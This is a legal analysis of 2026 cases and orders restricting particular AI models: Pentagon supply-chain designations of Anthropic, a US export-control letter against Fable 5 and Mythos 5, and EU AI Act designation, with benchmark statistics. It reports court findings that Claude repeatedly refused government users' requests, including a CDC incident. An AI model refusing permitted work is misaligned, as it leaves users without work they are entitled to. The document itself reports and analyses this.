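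In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government didn't dispute Anthropic's evidence that it has no access to its models once they are running on Pentagon systems, and it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

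The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin traced this distrust mainly to the company's public criticism. She noted that many suppliers of defence software could hide functions in an update. That shared risk is a poor reason to designate only one supplier. The government admitted in this case that other companies were in the same position, whereas DJI had to argue that point in its own case.

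The statute also required Hegseth to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered and why they would not work. He repeated the statute's wording but discussed no alternatives, either in the determination or in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees. The Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic under its ordinary contracting rules, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch to another supplier. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

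Lin also thought the stated reasons looked like a pretext. The government's whole explanation for the designation was Michael's four-page memo, which he wrote one working day after Hegseth announced the result. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court allowed an agency to start with a preferred outcome, but that agency had then spent six weeks reconsidering the issue.

Michael's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

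Lin concluded that the designation violated the statute and was arbitrary and capricious. She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it proper notice. She found Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation cancelled, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### Anthropic's loss in Washington

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, which sends challenges straight to the appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges gave less weight to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to court interference in how the military obtains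 AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that Claude's unpredictability might be reason enough to exclude it. Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that this is true of AI models in general. The government's lawyer emphasized trust more than unpredictability. Whitford (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach".

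In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from carrying out government users' requests more than once. A recent dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

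The two courts applied different definitions of a supply-chain risk. The statute in the Washington case refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The judges also disagreed about the facts. Katsas treated the refused requests and the dispute over the operation as evidence of risk. Lin gave little weight to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also noted that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon the company did not object to the operation.

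Katsas's ruling on notice is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which different judges on the same court had decided five weeks earlier. He was satisfied that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then let the company respond. The difference may come from the statutes, since the one used against Anthropic lets an agency delay notice for an urgent national security interest, while the one used against Hesai has no express provision on notice.

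The two Anthropic rulings may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, the government had appealed against a preliminary injunction that Lin issued in March, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling broadens the conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

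If the September ruling stands, regulators who want to restrict one model might not have to show that it is technically worse than its rivals, provided they can point to specific facts about the product or its maker. Katsas relied on what Claude had refused to do and what Anthropic had refused to sign, and neither requires a capability ranking.

### What this means for mixed benchmark results

We can only infer how a court would treat a model with mixed test results, because these five cases were about labels on companies and access to government contracts. A ban on selling a model to the public would rest on a different statute, and courts have much less power to review export controls than most other agency decisions. But where ordinary review applies, a judge would ask many of the same questions.

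Disagreement among benchmarks should not by itself cause the agency to lose in court. If one hacking benchmark ranks model A first and another ranks it third, the agency could rely on the first as long as it addresses the second. It might explain that the second mostly tests knowledge of security facts, while the danger is that a model could produce working attacks. A judge would probably defer to that explanation. If the agency ignored the second benchmark, A's developer could argue that the agency had overlooked an important aspect of the problem. The explanation could be short, but the agency would have to include it in the decision because its lawyers couldn't add it later.

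The low standard for factual findings would also help an agency whose results are uncertain. In the earlier example of two models that scored 66 and 60 on separate sets of 100 tasks, the chance that the higher-scoring model is really better is about 81%, with no other evidence. Most scientists wouldn't call that result significant, but a court could well decide that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate support for the agency's finding. The decision would be harder to defend if the agency called the lead clear or conclusive, because its own figures would contradict that claim.

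The wording of the decision could therefore matter as much as the scores. In each of these invented findings, the regulator has tested A and B on the same 100 programs:

| What the regulator writes about model A | What the tests found | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| It can find serious software flaws | A found 62 flaws | Upheld |
| It is the best model at finding flaws | A found 62 and B found 64 | Struck down, because the finding conflicts with the evidence |
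| It is the more dangerous model, because it is better at exploits, which matter more to attackers | A led on exploits and B led on finding flaws | Upheld, if the regulator explains why exploits matter more |
| It can find 62% of the serious flaws in the world's software | A found 62 flaws in the test programs | Struck down, because the finding misstates the test |

An official could misstate benchmark evidence in many ways, making an error like the Pentagon's about WuXi's shares. For example, the official might mistake how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts for how often it succeeds on a single attempt.

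A regulator with several good tests could copy the Pentagon's approach to WuXi and state that each result is enough on its own to justify the restriction. The developer would then have to discredit all of them. If the regulator combined the results into one index, a fault in a single benchmark might change the total and undermine the decision. But separate results don't help if they share a fault. The Pentagon's two claims about WuXi's drug studies both failed because officials had misread the same table.

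Lin's ruling also suggests that a court would suspect a pretext if officials tested the model only after announcing the restriction, or gave a new explanation once the developer sued. Lin found it hard to believe that agencies would work on sensitive projects with a company they thought might sabotage them. The government's own use of a powerful hacking model would be weaker evidence of pretext than in her case, because a government can sensibly use such a model for defence while keeping it away from criminals.

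### Winning in time

A developer could win in court and still lose most of its model's value if the restriction stays in force after the ruling. In *Hesai*, Judge Garcia sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the company on the list while officials corrected their procedure. Judge Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation outright because the government had violated the statute's substantive requirements as well as its procedural ones.

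Even a partial win can take years. DJI sued in October 2024, and 22 months later it was still waiting for a judge to rule on the blacked-out passage. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models catch up with the leading closed models on cybersecurity in six or seven months. A restricted model could therefore be out of date long before the final judgment.

A preliminary injunction, which suspends a decision while the case continues, is much faster. WuXi got one 57 days after it sued, and Anthropic got its first one in California in 17 days. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win and that it will suffer harm that a later judgment can't repair. Lost sales usually don't count, because a court can award damages for them later. But companies usually can't recover damages from the US government, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia counted the contracts that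 WuXi's customers had cancelled.

The court also weighs the company's losses against the public interest. Anthropic lost on this point in Washington in April. A developer whose model can write exploits might also lose if the judge believed that lifting the restriction would lead to serious attacks. The developer's best answer would be evidence that equally capable rival models are still on sale.

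## Could a US export-control order against one model be overturned?

A court could overturn such an order, but the company would have a harder case than DJI or WuXi had against the Pentagon. Those companies sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which let judges check whether the evidence supported the Pentagon's findings. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that kind of review. A company fighting an order like the one against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have to show that the Commerce Department lacked the power to issue it or had violated the Constitution. Proof that the department misread a benchmark would probably not be enough.

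### The two legal grounds

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two provisions in his letter of 12 June. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, Commerce can impose interim controls on them, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". So Congress foresaw letters to a single company. But the power applies to technology the government has identified through a process set out in the same section, and that process must include a public comment period.

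Lutnick sent his letter three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Four House members, two from each party, asked him whether he had followed the process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). His best answer may be that in 2018 Commerce invited comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence, but that request was very general and came years before either model existed.

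The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules Commerce issues under the Act. Section 744.22 restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) allows Commerce to tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for those purposes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

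Commerce has sent similar letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that those letters usually concern particular customers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world.

### Whether a model is "technology"

In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The plans for a missile part are one example. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed. The regulations' definition of technology does include "models", but that word dates from at least 1996 and was not written with AI models in mind.

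Whether the order could be overturned may depend on which part of the model Commerce wants to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, fit the definition best. He also sees an argument that some of a model's answers qualify, such as instructions that help someone develop a controlled hacking tool. Lutnick, however, restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

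### Whether access is an export

Anthropic's customers send prompts to the company's computers and get replies, but they never receive the model's weights. A control on the weights alone would therefore affect foreign employees who work with the weights, but hardly any customers. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

Commerce's own past statements make its position harder to defend. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology alone does not count as a "release" of it.

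Congress has also been considering a bill to cover this kind of use, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but it had not become law by late June. When two senators introduced their version, they said the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Senator McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Critics of the order ask why Congress would need the bill if Commerce already had the power.

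The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If a rival can use the answers to copy a model's abilities, giving access is a bit like handing over the technology. But people can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, and the regulations still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export. Distillation also justifies limiting heavy users more than it justifies blocking a Canadian programmer who asks one question.

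### Whether a rule about a few countries can cover the world

The military-intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order also shut out British and Canadian users. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule this way, but it thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Commerce could reply that the rule covers diversion. A Chinese intelligence agency could open an account through a company in a friendly country, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check who its users were. Lutnick's second letter, which cleared Mythos 5 for approved organisations, referred to "diversion risks", so he may have had this in mind. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues more broadly in the government's favour that it was prudent to stop access first and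 settle the technical dispute later. However, a ban on supplying all foreigners worldwide is not very specific, and paragraph (b) refers to "specific exports".

### Why weak evidence may not matter

Under the usual rules, these objections would give a company a good chance of winning. But section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts functions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Neither of its two exceptions, one of which is in the section on penalties, covers an order like Lutnick's. The National Academies noted that the 1979 export law, alone among the major export-control statutes, already had this exemption.

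A company can still argue that Commerce acted beyond its powers (*ultra vires*). In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Millett (2022) set out the test for the federal appeals court in Washington. The company must show that Congress has not expressly ruled out all review, that it has no other way to bring its claim, and that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. The first two conditions were not in dispute in that case. In discussing the third, Millett called *ultra vires* claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

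Commerce had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts to restricted recipients. FedEx argued that Commerce could not punish a courier that didn't know it was helping to break the law. It lost because the Act didn't clearly require such knowledge, and because courts give the government extra latitude on national security.

The court went further eleven days later in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022). Commerce had restricted exports to Changji Esquel, which had a spinning mill in Xinjiang, after concluding that the company used forced labour. Its regulations required "specific and articulable facts" for such a decision, and the company said there were none. The court refused to examine the evidence because this kind of review gives judges "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation".

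Under that approach, WuXi would probably have lost despite the Pentagon's mistake about its shares. A regulator might also win after calling model A the best at finding flaws even though model B had scored higher, because the court might never look at the scores.

The law has changed in one respect since 2022. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects this to cause trouble for Commerce, which relies heavily on broad terms such as "national security". The change may not help much in an *ultra vires* case, where the company must show a clear violation of the statute, not just a better reading of it. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court repeated the description of such claims as a "Hail Mary".

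### Which objections could still work

In this kind of lawsuit, it matters a great deal whether Congress or Commerce set the limit that the company relies on:

| Objection | Where the limit comes from | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce skipped the process for identifying emerging technology | The Act | Best of the four, but it affects only the first ground |
| A model is not technology | The Act and the regulations | Uncertain, because the definition is open to argument |
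| Remote access is not an export | Mainly the regulations and advisory opinions | Poor, unless the court thinks the Act clearly excludes it |
| The military-intelligence rule cannot cover the whole world | The regulations | Poor, because Katsas doubted that breaking an agency's own rules is enough |

The pending bill would carry little weight. Changji had pointed to a similar proposal, versions of which had passed both houses of Congress, and Katsas replied that Congress might just want to settle the argument. The senators' remark that the Act doesn't explicitly address remote access could even help Commerce, since it suggests that the Act doesn't clearly prohibit controls on it.

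Commerce can also answer the objection about process by pointing to the Act, which allows any other action "necessary to carry out" its purposes that the law doesn't otherwise prohibit. Katsas relied on this clause to uphold the restriction on Changji. A company could reply that Lutnick never cited the clause. Millett mentioned an earlier ruling that agencies must stand by their original justification even in *ultra vires* cases, though it is unclear how far that rule applies when the court won't review the explanation. The court may also uphold the order if it accepts the military-intelligence ground.

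R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises a different objection, that Lutnick imposed the kind of mandatory approval that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed ten days earlier. This is a fair criticism of the policy, but companies can't sue under the executive order.

### Constitutional claims

The exemption in section 4821 doesn't prevent a company from suing under the Constitution. Evidence about rival models matters to only some of the claims below.

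Anthropic could argue that the order denied it due process by taking away its right to sell its own products after 90 minutes' warning, without showing it the evidence. *Hesai* would support that argument, since the court there required specific reasons for skipping notice. The government's best answer is that this was an emergency and that it did give notice. IAPP reported that a White House official told Politico the order came "after begging them for hours to work with us". The government could add that the Supreme Court has never recognised a vested right to trade with foreign countries, but that argument is less convincing when the order was meant to take the models offline for Americans too. Even if Anthropic won, a court might only require Commerce to show the company the evidence and let it reply.

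A **free speech** claim could allege retaliation, which Anthropic argued successfully before Judge Lin. To win against Commerce, Anthropic would have to connect Lutnick's decision to its dispute with the Pentagon. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the export order helps that argument, but Commerce could cite Amazon's complaint and the limits it negotiated on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

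The other version treats the model's code or its answers as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that source code can be protected speech. Commerce would reply that it is controlling what a model can do to computers, not the ideas it expresses. If a judge agreed, the order would face the less demanding test that the Supreme Court used in 2025 to uphold the law against TikTok. The order would still have to avoid restricting much more speech than necessary, and a ban that stops foreigners from using Fable 5 to write poetry or check their accounts would be hard to defend on that point.

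Anthropic could also invoke the regulations' exception for published software. Commerce would probably say that Anthropic has never published the models, because customers see only their answers. But that would make it harder for Commerce to argue that giving customers those answers exports the models. Anthropic would have a similar problem, since it would be arguing both that the public has the software and that foreign customers never received it.

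A company can bring a "class of one" equal protection claim if the government deliberately treated it differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so. The House members asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same abilities and whether he had tested them all against the same standard, and a company would want the answers for this claim. But the government can easily show a rational basis, and one credible hacking test in which Mythos 5 ranked first might be enough. Disagreement between benchmarks therefore helps the government on this claim, because it can cite whichever result supports its order. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to allow such claims against decisions that depend on officials' individual judgment.

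**Bills of attainder.** The Constitution forbids Congress from passing a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. This doesn't apply to a letter from the Commerce Secretary, but it could matter if Congress banned Fable 5 by name. The company would have to show that the law was a punishment. The government would argue that the law was preventive. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that argument in 2018 for a law barring federal agencies from using software by the Russian company Kaspersky, and again in 2024 for the TikTok law. Congress could strengthen its position by lifting the ban once the model's safeguards met a stated standard.

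### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of testing these arguments in court, and the law firm HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada.

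Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and to grant a preliminary injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many US sanctions.

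Section 4821 is a direct obstacle to the second of these claims. In the third, Legion argued that the emergency-powers law's protection of "informational materials" from sanctions covers Fable 5, but Lutnick hadn't relied on that law. Legion's best claim was probably that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and there is no sign that the court ruled on any of this. The order Legion wanted cancelled is gone, so the case is probably moot, meaning the court can no longer give Legion anything useful. A court may still continue the case if the government lifted the order voluntarily and could easily reimpose it, or if the dispute is likely to recur for the same plaintiff but always ends too quickly for a ruling.

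The order lasted only 18 days, and even a preliminary injunction can take that long. Commerce can still send such letters, as its export-control chief reminded companies in July. But Legion would have to show that it was likely to be affected by such an order again, and a future letter might concern another company's model and different evidence. Anthropic would have a stronger argument on this point if it had sued. As things stand, the government can use a short order to get what it wants from a company, then lift the order before a judge decides whether it was legal.

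### A published control

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead set technical parameters for the models that worry it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the main export-control list. Such a control normally lasts a year, though Commerce can extend it. Commerce used the category in 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images, and required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. A similar control on Fable 5 would have spared Legion's developers.

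Unlike a private letter, a published control would let every developer read it and check its own models, and it would cover GPT-5.5 if that model met the parameters. It would also avoid applying a rule about a few countries to the whole world. But it would not settle whether remote access is an export, and section 4821 would still keep most arguments about the evidence out of court.

Benchmarks would matter more if Commerce controlled every model that reached a certain score. Suppose the rule covered any model that completed the UK's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, in at least three of ten attempts. On the published results, it would cover the first version of Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5, which fell one success short. Two models that each had a 25% chance of success per attempt would end up on opposite sides of that line about half the time. With a hundred attempts each and a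 threshold of thirty, that would still happen about a quarter of the time. Commerce could reduce the problem by retesting any model that came close to the line, or by setting the line well away from the scores of models it had already tested.

The best argument for a letter is that publishing a control takes time. If Commerce has good evidence that attackers are about to use a model, it may not be able to wait for a technical definition. It could send the letter first and publish a control soon afterwards, as it has often done with chips. Just Security says private letters often precede public rules. After the June order, however, Commerce lifted the controls without giving other developers a public definition of what had triggered them.

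## How can one model be designated under the EU AI Act, and how can its provider object?

An exemption from court review makes it hard for a company that loses a model to a US export order to get a court to look at the evidence. The EU's AI Act has no such exemption. It also separates the decision to classify a model as risky from the decision to take it off the market. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, which adds duties but leaves the model on sale. The Commission needs further grounds to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By late November 2026 there was no public sign that it had used either power against a named model, so the best guides are the text of the Act and EU court rulings about other products, including TikTok and an antibiotic for farm animals.

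### The compute presumption

Most leading models need no individual decision, because the law presumes high-impact capabilities once training takes more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore crosses the line after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, also counts the computing that goes into fine-tuning and into generating artificial training data. A model that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations in pretraining can still cross the line later, when its developer refines it.

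*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so this duty can begin before training ends. The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

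The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026, but the articles on designation, evaluation and withdrawal are unchanged in the Commission's updated text. The Commission itself must update the compute threshold or add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the technology.

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It must show that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

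High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the provider's obvious argument is that its model is far behind them. A developer might have used 2 × 10^25 operations inefficiently and produced a model that trails on every benchmark. If the model leads on even one, the Commission can cite that result, so disagreement among benchmarks weakens the provider's objection. A provider that notifies the Commission before training ends has no scores and can offer only forecasts.

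The closest precedent comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes several numerical thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in September 2023. ByteDance sued, arguing among other things that most of its market value came from its business in China. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2024) reports that the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed the case in July 2024.

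Under the Digital Markets Act, the burden of proof shifts to the company once the Commission shows that the presumption applies (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Raising doubts does not meet that burden, according to Noerr's *TikTok remains accountable under the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*. The court found that the Commission had made some errors, but ByteDance still lost because the errors did not decisively affect the outcome.

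A provider over the compute threshold would probably face a similar burden, because both laws require "sufficiently substantiated" arguments for an exception. But judges might be more open to a rebuttal under the AI Act. The number of people who use a platform is a fairly direct measure of the power that the DMA regulates, whereas computing power is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. If the Commission left the threshold unchanged for years, a provider could argue that the threshold no longer identified the most advanced models.

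ByteDance appealed the 2024 ruling to the Court of Justice, where the parties argued about the rebuttal standard, as Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* describes. In a case that Meta brought, the General Court again required strong evidence to rebut the presumptions but annulled the Commission's designation of Meta's Marketplace service, according to the law firm De Bandt.

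### Designating a model below the line

The ByteDance ruling is little help to the Commission when a model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, because no presumption applies. The Commission has to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. A closer DMA parallel is Apple's iPadOS, which the Commission designated in 2024 even though it did not meet all the numerical thresholds.

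In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission announced on 1 June that 60 independent experts would serve two-year terms on its scientific panel. They can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission decides whether to designate the model, and it can do so without an alert.

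The Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. Benchmarks appear in only one of them, alongside autonomy, adaptability and access to tools. Two others concern the number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The Commission could therefore designate a popular model that ranks well below the leaders in ability.

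Suppose that an invented model, E, is just good at hacking. This is how it might fare on each criterion:

| Annex XIII criterion | Model E | Does it support designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 40 billion | Probably not, if the leading models are much larger |
| Quality or size of the training data | 25 trillion tokens, with a lot of security code | Unclear |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^24 operations, 60% of the threshold | Not by itself |
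| Types of input and output | Text and code only | No |
| Benchmarks, autonomy and tools | 70% on a hacking test, where the best rival scores 66%; 55% on a general science test, where the best rival scores 85%; can run commands unaided for hours | Mixed |
| Reach in the EU market | 4,000 registered business users | No presumption |
| Registered end users | 300,000, but anyone can download the model without registering | Unclear |

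If the hacking test has 200 tasks and each model had its own random set, the 95% interval for E's 4-point lead runs from about −5 to +13. The Commission therefore can't say with confidence that E is the best at hacking. It doesn't have to, because "match or exceed" lets it argue that E is roughly level with the leaders, so chance is a smaller problem for it than the choice of test.

The Commission would have to explain why the hacking result should count for more than the science result. It could argue that hacking is one of the large-scale dangers the Act covers, that E's autonomy makes the skill more dangerous, and that a downloadable model reaches more people than its registered users. Its case would be stronger if it could also show that E scores well on a second hacking test, with proper elicitation and no practice on the tasks.

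E's provider could reply that Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" and for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality. E's 30-point deficit in science is good evidence that it is not equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models. The provider could add that E has few business users and modest computing power. On these facts the provider seems to have the better argument about capabilities, though a court might accept a well-reasoned decision that gave the most weight to hacking.

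A more specialised model would be even harder to designate, because these rules cover only general-purpose models. The provider of a small model that could do little except hack might argue that the rules don't apply to it. Instead of designating E alone, the Commission could add a hacking benchmark to the criteria for high-impact capabilities, which would apply to every general-purpose model.

### Asking for a reassessment

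The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess the designation once six months have passed since the decision. It has to give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

E might qualify without changing, since the standard rises as the leading models improve. If the best rivals reached 90% on the hacking test while E stayed at 70%, its provider could argue that E no longer matched them. That argument would be weaker if the Commission had relied on E's reach. Article 52 offers this reassessment only to providers of models the Commission has designated individually. It gives no similar right to a provider whose model is classified as having systemic risk under the compute presumption, even if the model is several years old.

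### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Comparison between models also affects what a provider has to do after classification. Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, a signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks are acceptable if the new model does not raise materially different dangers and scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider then does not need the independent outside evaluators that the Code otherwise requires.

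The reference model will usually be the signatory's own, because the signatory needs to know a lot about the model's design and safeguards. The comparison therefore gives a regulator little information about how rival companies' models rank.

The test is also stricter than it looks. If two equally capable models are tested on five independent benchmarks and there are no ties, the chance that the new model never scores higher than the reference model is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If the provider could ignore any lead of less than 1.96 standard errors, the chance of passing would rise to 0.975^5, or 88%. But in the earlier example of two models tested on separate sets of 100 tasks, that would mean ignoring a lead of up to 13 points. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of another part of the Code, interprets the Code by its ordinary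 meaning, context and purpose. By that method, a 13-point lead could not count as negligible. Providers that want the exemption would do better to use larger benchmarks, which reduce the standard error.

### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

Designation makes it easier for the Commission to investigate. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office can test a designated model for systemic risks, or test any general-purpose model if the documents leave doubt about the provider's compliance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the tests to keep the tasks secret.

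The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" measures where they are "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but oddly the article doesn't require an evaluation for this. A provider would argue that the Commission can't need less evidence for the harsher step. It could also cite a recital (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) that presents withdrawal as a way to enforce the Act's obligations. On that reading, a provider that had met all its obligations could keep its model on sale even if the model ranked first at hacking.

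A provider that refuses such a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also settle the matter by making the provider's proposed safeguards legally binding.

The nearest EU equivalent to the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is an interim measure. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can urgently keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and it makes an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. A jailbreak might justify this if it showed that the provider had failed to reduce a serious risk, but a high benchmark score alone would not. Whether the provider had failed would depend mostly on its own safeguards rather than its rivals' models.

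A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to impose interim bans. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but Articles 92 and 93 do not mention interim bans. EU law does not let the Commission add essential new powers when it fills in the details of a law, so a court would have to decide whether the power to impose interim bans is an essential new power.

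The recital in Springlex also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. Unless the matter is too urgent, that law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted versions, but they can't see the scientific panel's internal documents.

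### Enforcement since August 2026

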